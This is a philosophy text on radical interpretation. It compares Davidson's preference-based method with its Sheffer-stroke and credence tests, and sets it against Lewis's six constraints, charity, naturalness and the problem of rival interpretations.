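The speaker's other sentences can help too. When a learner says "That's a cow" in front of a bull, she may have taken the bull for a cow, or her word may cover both animals. Davidson suggests checking how she uses "That's an udder". Suppose she assents to it in front of cows but not bulls, and also holds that every cow has an udder. If she mistook the bull for a cow, she should take back "That's a cow" after a closer look. But this test works only if the interpreter is right about what she means by "udder" and "every". Davidson concedes that no rule or further evidence can compel an interpreter to attribute such a disagreement to different beliefs rather than different concepts.

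Psychologists have the same difficulty with people who seem to reason badly. In one well-known task, subjects see four cards showing E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must turn over only the cards needed to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on the other side. The right cards are E and 4, but many people turn over E and 5. Ludwig suggests that they may have taken the rule to imply its converse as well, as we do when a card shark says, "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace." Turning over the 5 would then be sensible, but they should also have turned over the 4, so Ludwig has to add that they weren't paying full attention. His explanation combines an unusual reading of the rule with a lapse in reasoning, and we can't tell from the cards people turn over how much to attribute to each.

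### Evidence that requires no translation

By 1980 Davidson no longer thought an interpreter could work only from a list of the sentences a speaker holds true. The interpreter also needs to know how strongly the speaker takes one sentence to support another. For example, if becoming more confident that there is a patter on the roof makes her more confident of some unknown sentence, that sentence may be about rain. To know this, the interpreter needs her credences, and has to infer them from her preferences. Desire was already involved, since an interpreter can't tell that a speaker sincerely assents to something without assuming a good deal about her purposes.

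In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson tries to derive belief, desire and meaning from one kind of evidence, namely which of two sentences an agent would rather have true. An interpreter could in principle record this preference without understanding either sentence.

The interpreter can't use Ramsey's method, because it relies on gambles described in words, such as "a bicycle if the coin lands heads and an umbrella if it lands tails". Until he has interpreted much of the agent's language, he can't tell whether she takes a sentence to describe a gamble. Jeffrey's theory gives gambles no special place. It requires only that the things the agent ranks can be combined with "not", "and" and "or". If the interpreter can find her words for these, he can apply the theory to her sentences without knowing anything else about what they mean.

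### Finding a word for "not both"

A connective is truth-functional if the truth or falsity of the parts settles that of the whole. The Sheffer stroke, written p | q and meaning "not both p and q", is useful because we can define all the other truth-functional connectives from it. For example, p | p means "not both p and p", or "not p". "Both p and q" is (p | q) | (p | q), and "p or q" is (p | p) | (q | q). We can also write a tautology without knowing what q means, because q | (q | q) means "not both q and not q".

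Davidson's test relies on the fact that a sentence and its negation can't both be good news. In Jeffrey's theory, their desirabilities, weighted by credence, average out to the desirability of the tautology, which is 0. If Nadia gives promotion a credence of 0.4 and a desirability of 1, the desirability of not getting promoted must be about −0.67, since 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.67) ≈ 0. So if a connective in her language means "not both", joining a sentence to itself with that connective negates it, and she can't prefer both the sentence and its negation to the tautology.

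- If she ranks p above q | (q | q), she does not also rank p | p above it.
- If she ranks p below q | (q | q), she does not also rank p | p below it.

An interpreter who understands none of her words can check this for every p and q. A connective meaning "if … then" would pass trivially, because "if p then p" is a tautology. Davidson therefore also requires that p | p and q | q differ in desirability for at least some p and q. He claims that only "not both" meets the two requirements.

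Davidson arrived at this test on his third attempt. In 1978 he looked for "neither … nor", and assumed that someone who prefers p to q must prefer "not q" to "not p". Nadia's preferences are a counterexample. She prefers "promotion" (desirability 1) to "promotion or no change" (0.8), but she prefers the negation of the first (−0.67) to the negation of the second (−0.8). Davidson knew that the assumption was safe only for probabilistically independent sentences, but he had no test for independence.

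In 1979 he tried "either … or, but not both", and assumed that the desirability of a sentence formed this way lies between those of its two parts. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger showed him that this is also false. In an example based on Rabinowicz's, someone is equally likely to get nothing, a bicycle or a holiday, worth 0, 2 and 3 to her. The news that she will get nothing or the bicycle is worth 1, and the news that she will get nothing or the holiday is worth 1.5. If exactly one of these reports is true, she will get the bicycle or the holiday, so the news that exactly one is true is worth 2.5.

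Rabinowicz finds gaps in the final version too. If the connective means "neither … nor", then q | (q | q) is a contradiction. Contradictions have no place in Jeffrey's ranking, so there is nothing to compare p with and the test cannot fail. An easy repair is to require that she rank at least one sentence as high as q | (q | q). Connectives that are not truth-functional, such as "it is improbable that both", are harder to exclude. Rabinowicz points out that the interpreter could exclude them if he also knew which sentences she held true and which false, but Davidson wanted to use preferences alone. The method is also circular, since the interpreter finds her connectives by assuming that her preferences fit Jeffrey's theory, and he can't check this until he knows her connectives.

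Rabinowicz doesn't think either difficulty is fatal. The interpreter can guess that some word means "not both", work out the consequences, and try another word if the speaker's preferences turn out to make no sense.

### From credences to meanings

Once the interpreter knows the connectives, he can compare her credences. Suppose two sentences would be equally good news. If the negation of one would be worse news than the negation of the other, she must have been more confident of that one, since losing something hurts more if you were counting on it. Davidson also gives a formula for the credence itself:

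P(s) = 1 / (1 − V(s)/V(not s))

For Nadia's promotion, this is 1/(1 + 1/0.67), or 0.4. If everything works, the interpreter ends up with a credence and a desirability for every sentence in her language, but he understands only its logical words.

He then works out the grammar of her sentences from patterns in what she believes. For example, someone who holds "a = b" and "Fa" true will normally hold "Fb" true, whatever "F" means, and this helps him identify her sign for "=". Next he observes what causes her credences to change. If her credence in some sentence is high when the coffee is ready and low when it is not, he tentatively concludes that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. He interprets more theoretical sentences by finding out what she counts as evidence for them. Davidson wanted to show how an interpreter could in principle arrive at belief, desire and meaning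 together, with none of them known at the start. He did not suppose that anyone really learns a language this way.

Jeffrey's theory doesn't determine a unique set of credences, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that this leaves meaning undetermined too. Nadia's preferences fit a credence in promotion of 0.4 or 0.6 equally well. Suppose we don't know her language, everybody in the office can see she is about to be promoted, and we count a sentence as held true if her credence in it is above one half. If her credence is 0.6, charity favours reading the sentence as "I will be promoted", since she is then right. If it is 0.4, she holds the sentence false, and the same reading makes her wrong about something obvious, so charity favours a different one.

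Davidson accepted this freedom and compared it to the freedom he already expected in translation. It is probably less damaging than Hattiangadi and Stefánsson suggest, because it hardly affects sentences of which the speaker is nearly certain. If her credence in a sentence is close to 1, learning that it is true tells her almost nothing new, so its desirability is close to 0 and the rival credences are also close to 1. The interpreter can therefore rely on what she thinks about coffee right in front of her. He can rely less on what she thinks about things she is unsure of and cares about, as with Nadia and her promotion.

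### Wanting, expecting and dreading

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also mention, but set aside, a difficulty about the evidence itself. If someone picks one sentence over another, it is hard for an observer to tell whether she picked it because she wants it to be true or because she thinks it is true. A stranger who points to a card reading "It will rain tomorrow" may be hoping for rain or predicting it. An experimenter could show that her choice is about what she wants by making the chosen sentence true, but he would have to know what the sentence means, and he could not make a sentence about tomorrow's rain true.

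Davidson admits that the interpreter needs some way to detect this preference. He is not very worried about mistaking another attitude for it, because he thinks the theory would then produce nothing intelligible. He seems to be right about mistaking expecting for wanting. Suppose the stranger always picks the sentence she thinks more likely. Nothing is more likely than a tautology, so whenever she is unsure of a sentence, both it and its negation rank below the tautology. "Not both" would therefore fail the interpreter's test for it, and so would every other truth-functional connective in her language. An interpreter who mistook her expectations for wishes would get stuck at the first step.

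However, he would not get stuck if she picked the sentence that she would rather have false. If we reverse a ranking that fits Jeffrey's theory, the reversed ranking fits it too, with the same credences and with a minus sign in front of every desirability. The interpreter would find the right connectives and credences, and so go on to find the right meanings for her sentences, but he would conclude that she hoped for everything she dreaded. This is the same problem as with Felix, the chess player whose moves fit a desire to lose as well as a desire to win, and the structure of her preferences doesn't solve it either. Davidson could reply that charity applies to desires as well, because he wanted interpreters to assume that people largely share their needs and values. An interpreter who finds that someone wants hunger and toothache should suspect that he has reversed the ranking.

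### Running out of sentences

Rabinowicz's main objection is that no language has enough sentences for Davidson's purposes. Bolker's theorem, on which Jeffrey's method depends, requires the set of things an agent ranks to be atomless, which means roughly that one can divide any possibility further. The set must also be complete, which for sentences means that for any collection of them, even an infinite one, the language has a sentence exactly as strong as all of them together. It must then also have a sentence that is true if and only if at least one of them is.

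A language with finitely many non-equivalent sentences is not atomless, because some of its consistent sentences are too specific for any other sentence to divide. A language with infinitely many can be atomless, but then it is not complete. Suppose someone will toss a coin until it lands heads, and consider the sentences "The first head comes on toss 1", "The first head comes on toss 2", and so on. In a complete language, every selection of these sentences would have its own sentence, true if and only if one of those selected is true. Georg Cantor proved that there are more such selections than there are whole numbers. But sentences are finite strings of words, so a language has no more sentences than there are whole numbers, and most of the selections have no sentence.

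So Davidson can't simply replace Jeffrey's propositions with sentences and keep the theorem. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson endorse this objection. Rabinowicz thinks Davidson's best reply is that an approximate result would be enough, since Davidson never expected interpretation to settle everything. The reply is promising, because anyone who can talk about coin tosses can divide a possibility as finely as she likes, and it would be surprising if what she meant by "coffee" depended on irregular infinite selections that she could never express. But Rabinowicz is right that somebody would have to prove that the theorem approximately holds for such a language, and he found nothing about the problem in Davidson's papers. Real people are a greater difficulty, because they have preferences about only a few fairly short sentences. When Nadia's review had just three possible results, her preferences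 fitted credences that Bolker's transformation would never have produced, and a language with few sentences leaves the same sort of extra freedom.

### Water and H₂O

Interpreters also have to decide how finely to divide contents. Omar is thirsty and wants water. He has never learned chemistry and refuses to drink from a bottle labelled "H₂O" because he thinks it may contain something nasty. Does he want the water in the bottle?

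The answer depends on what contents are. Lewis took the content of an attitude to be the set of possible worlds, or ways the world could be, in which the belief is true or the desire is satisfied. Water is H₂O and, on the usual view, could not have been anything else. So "the bottle contains water" and "the bottle contains H₂O" are true in the same worlds and, on Lewis's view, have the same content. If contents are more fine-grained than sets of worlds, the two sentences can have different contents, and Omar can believe one without believing the other.

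Suppose that drinking water is worth 10 to him and drinking something nasty is worth −20. We can explain his refusal in either way.

| | Finer contents | Coarser contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence that the bottle contains H₂O | 1 | 0.3 |
| Credence that the bottle contains water | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Credence that H₂O is water | 0.3 | 1 |
| Credence that the label "H₂O" is a name for water | 0.3 | 0.3 |
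| Value of drinking from the bottle | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11 |

Omar is ignorant of a fact of chemistry if we use finer contents, but he can't be if we use coarser ones, because "H₂O is water" then has the same content as any other necessary truth, and he is certain of those. We then have to explain his ignorance differently, most naturally by a belief about the label. The coarser contents are simpler, but the interpreter has to do more work to assign beliefs.

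The interpreter also has to be more careful about what people say. If we ask Omar whether there is H₂O in the bottle, he reads the label and says yes without hesitation. Davidson writes that a sentence held true plus an interpretation equals a belief. On the coarser view, Omar would then be certain that the bottle contains water, and his refusal to drink from it would be absurd. The interpreter has to say instead that Omar holds the sentence true because he trusts the label, although his credence in the proposition it expresses is only 0.3.

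Davidson interprets a sentence by stating when it is true, not by assigning it a set of worlds, but the problem remains. Omar's sentence "There is H₂O in the bottle" is true if and only if there is H₂O in the bottle, and also if and only if there is water in the bottle. Only the second statement makes his refusal look foolish, so an interpreter has a reason to prefer the first. But this reason comes from what Omar believes and wants, not from the sentence's truth conditions.

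Beliefs about words plausibly explain Omar's ignorance, but they work less well for arithmetic. A caterer who wants to seat her guests in equal rows of seven is pleased to hear that 13 × 7 people are coming and annoyed to hear that 91 are. Since 13 × 7 is 91 in every possible world, she has received the same news twice if we use the coarser contents. To explain her annoyance, we would then have to say that she is unsure which number "91" stands for. But she can count to 91 and would notice if a guest were missing, so it seems much more likely that she knows what "91" means and just hasn't divided it by seven.

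## Could one set of constraints fix beliefs, desires and meanings together?

Davidson's interpreter works only from evidence about which sentences a speaker would rather have true. Lewis's interpreter knows every physical fact about her subject, Karl, so she can use anything he does and anything that has ever happened to him. In "Radical Interpretation" Lewis asks which rules lead from those facts to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He proposes six, though he thinks some might be redundant and he might have missed others.

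### What the interpreter has to find

Lewis divides the answer into three parts. His examples have Karl speaking Pig Latin, which moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". One part of the answer describes Karl's attitudes in our language, for instance by saying that he is almost certain that snow is white. Another describes the same attitudes in his language, by saying that he is almost certain of what "Ownsnay isyay itewhay" expresses. The remaining part gives the meanings of his sentences, chiefly by stating when each is true. (Lewis labels the three parts Ao, Ak and M.)

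An interpreter could know something about what Karl believes without knowing what his words mean. If she saw him run from a lion, she would know that he believed a lion was there, but not how he would say so. If she heard him sincerely say "Ownsnay isyay itewhay", she would know that he held the sentence true, but not that it was about snow.

Lewis assumes that the physical facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means, as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not differ in any of these. The rules that connect the physical facts to beliefs, desires and meanings come from what everyone knows about people. He excludes specialist science, because a theory built on it might no longer be about belief and desire in the ordinary sense.

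| Constraint | What it connects | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charity | Karl's attitudes and his life history | He believes and wants what he ought to, given that history |
| Rationalization | His attitudes and his movements | His attitudes give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | His attitudes and his meanings | He tries to say only what is true, and expects the same of others |
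| Generativity | His meanings with one another | A finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the truth conditions of all his sentences |
| Manifestation | His attitudes in his own language and his readiness to speak | What he would say is normally what he strongly believes |
| Triangle | His attitudes in both languages and his meanings | He has the same attitudes whichever language describes them |

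For Rationalization, Lewis counts only bare movements as behaviour, such as Karl's fingers moving along a certain path. Karl signing a cheque doesn't count, because that description already assumes something about his intentions. The beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give the movement he makes the highest expected utility of all those open to him.

Rationalization is a weak constraint by itself. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, points out that we can make almost any beliefs fit someone's behaviour by adjusting the desires, as with the doctor who prescribed the drug. Charity helps because it takes her history into account. If half of the feverish patients she has treated had infections, anyone who learns from experience in the usual way would have a credence of about 0.5 that this patient has one. Rationalization then implies only that she considers a missed infection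 worse than a needless treatment. If one in ten had infections, her credence should be about 0.1, and she must consider a missed infection more than nine times as bad.

### Charity without agreement

A crude principle of charity would attribute our own beliefs and desires to Karl wherever the other constraints allow. Lewis rejects this principle because Karl's life may have given him good reason to believe false things.

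Suppose that Karl, like us, estimates risks by Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of bad outcomes, adds two to the number of trials, and divides the first sum by the second. He and we have each eaten wild mushrooms 98 times. Karl has never fallen ill, so he puts the risk at 1/100. We fell ill 19 times, so we put it at 20/100. Like us, Karl values a good meal at 1 and an illness at −10, so another plate of mushrooms has an expected utility of 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.9 for him and 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 for us. He wants the mushrooms and we do not, although he learns in the same way as we do and cares about the same things. An interpreter who insisted on agreement would attribute our higher risk estimate to Karl, and would then need to attribute some strange desire to him to explain why he keeps eating them.

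Lewis therefore asks for agreement at a deeper level. Some common method of learning must be able to lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Some common system of basic values must likewise be able to turn our beliefs into roughly our desires, and Karl's beliefs into roughly his. Lewis asks only for an approximate match because upbringing also affects the method and the values. Karl may never have learned to distrust hasty generalizations, or he may have learned to like raw eel. Common sense doesn't tell us exactly how upbringing has such effects, so we can't build them into the principle, and Lewis advises against applying it too strictly.

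One objection is that the interpreter is still judging Karl by her own standards. Lewis agrees and asks, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" But the standards are not just personal. Elliott takes Lewis's "we" to mean human beings, and supposes that Lewis would have allowed Martians to have other basic desires. There are also limits to how much basic desires vary among humans. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) says that we could make no sense of a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

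### What "Ionlay!" means

Truthfulness connects Karl's attitudes to his words. If the interpreter proposes that "Ionlay!" is true when a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it unless a lion is present, and he should believe that one is when he hears it. He should believe that the people he talks to have the same desire and respond to the word in the same way. He should also believe that they expect all this of him, and that they expect him to believe that they do, or at least that they have no contrary expectations. Lewis calls this pattern a convention of truthfulness. Karl's attitudes would not fit the proposal that "Ionlay!" is true when a tiger is present, because he is happy to call it out when he sees a lion and no tiger.

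These attitudes concern only lions, people and a sound, so the interpreter can attribute them to Karl before she knows what any of his words mean. This matters for whether she can solve the problem in steps.

Davidson disliked this part of the theory. Lewis analysed a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a recurring coordination problem, in this case getting speakers and hearers to pair sounds with meanings in the same way. According to Bennett, in *Davidson Review*, Davidson thought the appeal to regularity was the analysis's critical weakness. He had some reason to think so, since if your companion calls a ketch a yawl, you may understand her the first time, with no regularity to guide you. But Lewis could reply that you work out her unusual meaning with the help of many other words that she uses as you do.

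The Triangle constraint then connects the two descriptions of Karl. If "Ionlay!" is true when a lion is present, and Karl has a credence of 0.9 in what "Ionlay!" expresses, he must have a credence of 0.9 that a lion is present. Lewis adds that this works only if truth conditions are "of a sufficiently rich sort". Making them rich enough can be hard, as in the case of Omar, who says that there is H₂O in the bottle but doubts that there is water in it.

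### Can the interpreter solve the problem in steps?

Lewis compares three ways of using the constraints. The first borrows as much as possible from Davidson and relies on the sentences Karl holds true. To identify these, the interpreter must know when he has a reason to lie, which requires already knowing some of his beliefs and desires. She therefore has to work back and forth between the sentences he holds true and his beliefs and desires.

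1. Give Karl provisional beliefs and desires by using Charity.
2. Use these to set aside the occasions when he has a reason to deceive anyone. Then use Manifestation to infer which sentences he believes from what he is disposed to say.
3. Revise his beliefs and work out his meanings together, respecting the Triangle constraint and striking a balance between Charity and Generativity.
4. Use Rationalization to find desires that explain his behaviour given those beliefs, and translate the desires into his language.
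5. Check whether the new attitudes would change the result of step 2. If they would, go back to it.

Lewis doubts that this method is adequate. It makes no use of Truthfulness, and it uses Rationalization to correct Karl's desires but not his beliefs. Suppose Karl looks at a frozen lake, says something, and strolls across it. We think that the ice is thin, so under Charity the interpreter attributes the same belief to him and may favour reading his remark as "The ice is thin." By the time she considers his stroll, she has settled his beliefs, and she can only conclude that he doesn't mind drowning. If she had considered the stroll sooner, she might have inferred that he expected the ice to hold, and that his remark meant something else.

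Lewis prefers almost the opposite order. The interpreter first uses Charity and Rationalization to work out all of Karl's attitudes, described in our language, from his evidence and behaviour. At this stage she treats his speech like any other behaviour. When he makes the sound "Ionlay!", she might explain it by his belief that a lion is coming and his desire to make his friends run. Next she looks for meanings that fit these attitudes by Truthfulness and that follow from simple rules, as Generativity requires. Finally she uses the Triangle constraint to describe Karl's attitudes in his own language. Manifestation should then be satisfied without further work.

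The last approach is what Lewis calls "the obvious holistic non-method". The interpreter tries every complete assignment of attitudes and meanings and keeps whichever fits the six constraints best. Lewis says falling back on this approach would be no great defeat, since he isn't looking for a practical method.

The comparison shows that interdependence does not by itself rule out solving in steps. In the two sets of equations below, b, d and m stand for belief, desire and meaning.

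b + d = 10, b − d = 2, m = b + 1

b + d = 10, b + m = 9, d + m = 7

Each set has exactly one solution, and in each set an assumption about one unknown affects the others. But in the upper set, the equations without m show that b is 6 and d is 4, and then m must be 7. In the lower set, finding any of the unknowns requires all three equations. Someone who looked only at b + d = 10 might conclude that b and d were indeterminate, when b is 6, d is 4 and m is 3. Lewis suspects that Davidson's problem is misleading in this way, because beliefs and meanings may be badly indeterminate given only Davidson's constraints but fairly determinate once the others are added.

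Lewis's own method faces the same test. It passes if facts about meaning put no further constraint on Karl's attitudes, as m puts none on b and d in the upper set. Lewis says only that he hopes this is the case. Karl's belief that a lion is near affects what he does in many ways, but his belief that Napoleon died in 1821 may affect nothing except what he says. Suppose that two assignments of belief explain his remarks about Napoleon equally well, but one of them would give his language an absurdly complicated grammar. Generativity counts against that assignment, but Lewis's interpreter uses Generativity only after she has settled Karl's beliefs. She could keep both assignments until she reaches the grammar, but if she had to keep many, she would be close to trying every complete assignment.

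### Karl and others of his kind

In postscripts to a reprint of the 1974 paper in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) says that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way. If Karl is human, the interpreter should look for the best interpretation of humans in general. A careless reader of the 1974 paper could conclude instead that Karl's beliefs and desires are whichever ones make best sense of his own behaviour.

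Lewis compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. Some physical state of its hardware is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Suppose one calculator has a fault that makes the state do something different. Nothing about this calculator alone would connect the state with that number, but Lewis thinks that when the calculator is in the state, it still has 6099241494 in register 17.

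The interpreter therefore needs a general scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states. The best scheme is the one that best satisfies the constraints across the whole kind, at different times and in the different ways that Karl and others might have been. Karl has the attitudes that this scheme assigns to his state, even if they explain his own behaviour badly. So the paralysed man in Tsakas's example can hope for recovery although he can do nothing about it, because he may be in a state that typically leads other people to seek treatment.

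Lewis takes seriously the worry that Karl's beliefs shouldn't depend on what happens in other people, and he offers a compromise. Karl's belief is a state inside Karl, but what makes that state a belief with a certain content depends partly on others. The dependence is limited, because most members of a kind must be typical. Lewis also admits that it may be unclear which kind Karl belongs to, and that Karl's attitudes may then be partly indeterminate. If human brains differ enough, the relevant kind may include only Karl and the ways he might have been. This seems a more serious possibility for beliefs than for pain, since people acquire their beliefs through very different histories, and the same belief may well involve different connections in different brains.

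Lewis also denied being a behaviourist, and Elliott quotes a letter in which he calls the 1974 paper "too behaviouristic". Lewis explains that the paper began as a conversation with Davidson and that he conceded too much common ground. A behaviourist says that a person has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of how the person is disposed to behave. Lewis instead says that an inner state has as its content the system of beliefs and desires that best makes sense of the behaviour the state typically causes.

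The inner state he has in mind is a person's whole system of beliefs and desires, which may or may not divide into separate beliefs. Stalnaker quotes his comparison of this system to a map of Melbourne. We might cut just the sentence "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" out of a page of writing, but any piece of a map that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy will show other things as well.

In the postscripts, Lewis also corrects how Karl's beliefs are to be described. He wants the description to include first-person beliefs, because Karl might think that he himself is a fool and that Karl is not, if he doesn't realize that he is Karl. Lewis also warns against relying on ordinary belief reports. In Saul Kripke's example, Pierre has heard that a city called "Londres" is pretty, and we can say that he believes London is pretty. If the city called "Londres" had been Bristol, we would say that he believed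 Bristol was pretty, though nothing in his head would be different. The interpreter should attribute to Pierre the belief that guides his behaviour, which is that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty.

### Elliott's replies to Lewis's critics

Elliott thinks that many objections to Lewis depend on reading the 1974 paper without Lewis's later work. Hattiangadi, for example, compares Charity and Rationalization to two voters. Charity ranks interpretations by how well Karl's beliefs fit the evidence he has had, and Rationalization ranks them by how well his attitudes explain what he has done. On this picture, the correct interpretation is the best compromise between their votes and that of a third voter, who favours natural contents.

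Elliott objects that both voters would ignore how Karl would have behaved if he had received different evidence. Karl may be afraid of clowns, and disposed to run at the sight of a red nose, even if he never sees a clown. Similarly, on both interpretations, the doctor prescribes the drug, but the interpretations can differ on whether she would stop after a negative test result, which she may never receive.

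Lewis's later theory takes these dispositions into account. In simplified form, a state counts as having credences P and utilities U only if the following holds for every piece of evidence e that the agent might receive. Learning e would put her into a state with credences P(· | e), meaning her old credences updated on e, and with the same utilities U. She would then do whatever had the highest expected utility by those credences and utilities. The interpretation of each state therefore depends on the interpretation of the states before and after it. Lewis called such requirements principles of fit. He added principles of humanity, which favour reasonable attitudes when several interpretations fit equally well. (He knew that the simplified version was unrealistic, since among other things it leaves out intentions and does not allow basic desires to change.)

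Other critics suspect that this method is circular. To use Charity, the interpreter needs to know what Karl has experienced, and people's expectations can affect what they see and hear. To use Rationalization, she needs to know what Karl believes his options are. Elliott replies that she can work out experiences and options along with everything else. For example, a state that round things usually cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but only if it also leads to suitable beliefs.

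Elliott's treatment of options uses Robert Williams's example of an "option-fatalist", who believes at every moment that whatever she does is the only thing she can do. Rationalization can never rule out this interpretation, because the only available option is always the best one. But a person with reasonable starting beliefs and an ordinary life would hardly come to believe this, so the constraints on evidence count against it. This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, since the physical causes of experience and the physical movements of the body still constrain the interpretation, but it adds experiences and options to the unknowns.

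Lewis held that common sense expects people to be only roughly rational. Critics also often say that he gives people whichever attitudes would make them as rational as possible, but Elliott finds no such claim in his work. If a woman writes last year's date in January, an interpreter who wanted to maximize her rationality would have to look for a belief that justified it, whereas Lewis's interpreter can call it an ordinary mistake. However, Lewis never specified how much irrationality common sense allows, or what kinds. An interpreter would need to know this to separate Felix's love of attacking from his errors at chess.

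Finally, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that Lewis's theory depends on a representation theorem whose conditions real people don't meet. Elliott answers that Lewis doesn't need those conditions, because he tried to derive belief and desire from evidence and limits on what is reasonable, as well as from preferences.

Lewis also does not have to assume that hypothetical choices reveal preferences. Elliott imagines Karl cycling towards another cyclist who is on the wrong side of the path. Karl would most like to change lanes, then to continue and let the other cyclist go round him, and least like to stop. To test his preference between continuing and stopping, we might ask what he would do if he could not change lanes. But if he discovered that he could not, he might suspect that the other cyclist could not either, and stop. That choice would reflect his changed beliefs and mislead us about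 what he prefers now.

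## How many rival interpretations survive the constraints?

In "Radical Interpretation", Lewis grants that the truth conditions of Karl's sentences leave open how to divide the sentences into parts and what each part means. He also grants that his constraints may conflict, so that several interpretations of, say, a compulsive thief with confused desires are equally good compromises. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes, what he wants or when his sentences are true. If anyone proved that the known constraints allow this, he writes, the proof would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints.

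He called this a credo, and no example could refute it, since he would answer each new one by looking for another constraint. It still commits him to something, because he holds that the constraints come from what everyone already knows about people, so a rule made up just to break a tie would not count.

### Fahrenheit and Centigrade

Davidson expected more rival interpretations than Lewis did, but worried less about them because he thought they were like the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales. A fixed rule converts readings between the two scales, and whichever of two objects is hotter on one is also hotter on the other. This suggests a test. Two interpretations differ only in scale if we can convert one into the other and they always match on which of two things the agent thinks is more likely, which she wants more, and when her beliefs are true. Ana's beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10 pass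 this test. Nadia's two sets of credences fail it, because she thinks promotion is more likely than dismissal according to only one of them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's example of two rival interpretations that both satisfy the constraints. One interpreter says that "Rome" refers to Rome and that "is a city in Italy" is true of Italian cities. Another says that "Rome" refers to the area a hundred miles south of Rome and that "is a city in Italy" is true of areas a hundred miles south of Italian cities. The change to the name offsets the change to the predicate, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is true in the same circumstances on both accounts. As with temperature scales, problems arise only from mixing the two. An interpreter who took the name from the second account and the predicate from the first would have the speaker say that a patch of the Tyrrhenian Sea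 is an Italian city. Lewis could accept this rivalry too, since the accounts differ only over the parts of sentences.

Davidson's other example resembles the yawl and the ketch, but is harder to accept as a change of scale. Someone calls emeralds "blue". We can say that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought that we may choose either account if we stick to it, even though they differ on whether her belief is true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that William Child and Ian Hacking both doubted that such indeterminacy is as superficial as Davidson suggested. As with the yawl, the other things she says and does would often help us choose. If she buys an emerald to match a navy coat and is surprised when it arrives, she was wrong about emeralds. The two accounts would be truly tied only if no such evidence would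 ever appear, and then it is less clear that there is any fact on which they differ.

### Kind Karl and cruel Karl

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis himself found rivals that are much further apart by considering an interpreter who uses only principles of fit. These principles require an interpretation on which Karl updates his beliefs on his evidence and does what is best by his own lights. Two possible worlds count as equivalent here if Karl receives the same evidence and does the same things in both. Fit depends only on Karl's total credence in each group of equivalent worlds and on how good he thinks the worlds in that group are on average. The interpreter can therefore swap the credences and values of two equivalent worlds, and the new interpretation will fit the same behavior.

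Suppose Karl puts a banknote in a collecting tin for famine relief in a distant village. Each credence in this example is his credence in a result, given what he does with the banknote.

| | Kind Karl: credence | Kind Karl: value | Cruel Karl: credence | Cruel Karl: value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives, and the villagers eat | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gives, and the villagers starve | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
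| Expected value of giving | 9 | | 9 | |
| Keeps it, and the villagers eat | 0.2 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Keeps it, and the villagers starve | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Expected value of keeping it | 2 | | 2 | |

Karl's donation to a charity can be interpreted in two ways. Kind Karl wants to feed the villagers and thinks his money will help, while cruel Karl wants them to starve and thinks his money will help starve them. These interpretations differ by more than a change of scale, yet later evidence need not separate them. If the charity sends a photograph of well-fed villagers, Karl could have received the same photograph whether or not they had eaten. The interpreter can therefore say that cruel Karl takes it as a sign that they starved, so both Karls smile at it.

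Lewis concludes that fit alone does not rule out enough interpretations, so charity is needed too. He takes charity to include favouring contents that involve natural properties, which are roughly those whose instances really resemble one another. Green is fairly natural, but Nelson Goodman's invented property grue is not, since a thing is grue if it is green until a certain date and blue afterwards. If that date is still to come, everyone who has seen only green emeralds has also seen only grue ones, but on this view we should credit people with the belief that emeralds are green. We should likewise credit Karl with a basic desire for a long life, rather than a desire for a long life unless he was born on a Monday and, if he was, for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

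Lewis uses the same preference to answer a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Everything a pupil has ever done or said might be consistent with intending to "quadd" rather than add. Quadding gives the same results as adding for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number is above some limit. Lewis replies that adding is the more natural of the two, so she intends to add unless something counts against it. She could still intend to quadd if, for example, she decided to tease philosophers by quadding from tomorrow, because that decision would fit badly with an intention to add. Lewis thinks that being natural is part of what makes a content the right one to assign, and he doesn't present this as a discovery about human psychology, so no experiment could show that people mostly think in terms of grue.

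Naturalness does not help rule out cruel Karl, however, because starving is as natural a property as eating, so the other parts of charity have to rule him out. Karl has seen posters and news reports saying that the charity feeds people, and nothing in his life has given him a reason to expect the opposite. The cruel interpretation would also give him a basic desire that we find hard to understand. Charity excludes only a cruelty that has left no trace in anything that has happened to Karl or that he would ever do. If somebody had convinced him that the charity poisons its food, his history would support that belief, and his gift would then count as evidence of a cruel desire.

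### The bubble

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, extends Lewis's argument from single cases like this one to everything beyond a person's reach. He imagines that Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end, so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that Karl wants to be rich in an ordinary world and thinks he lives in one. But we could explain the blow just as well by saying that Karl thinks the world behaves normally within a few hundred miles of him and that nothing exists farther away. On this interpretation, he wants to be rich in a world like that and doesn't care what happens in ordinary ones.

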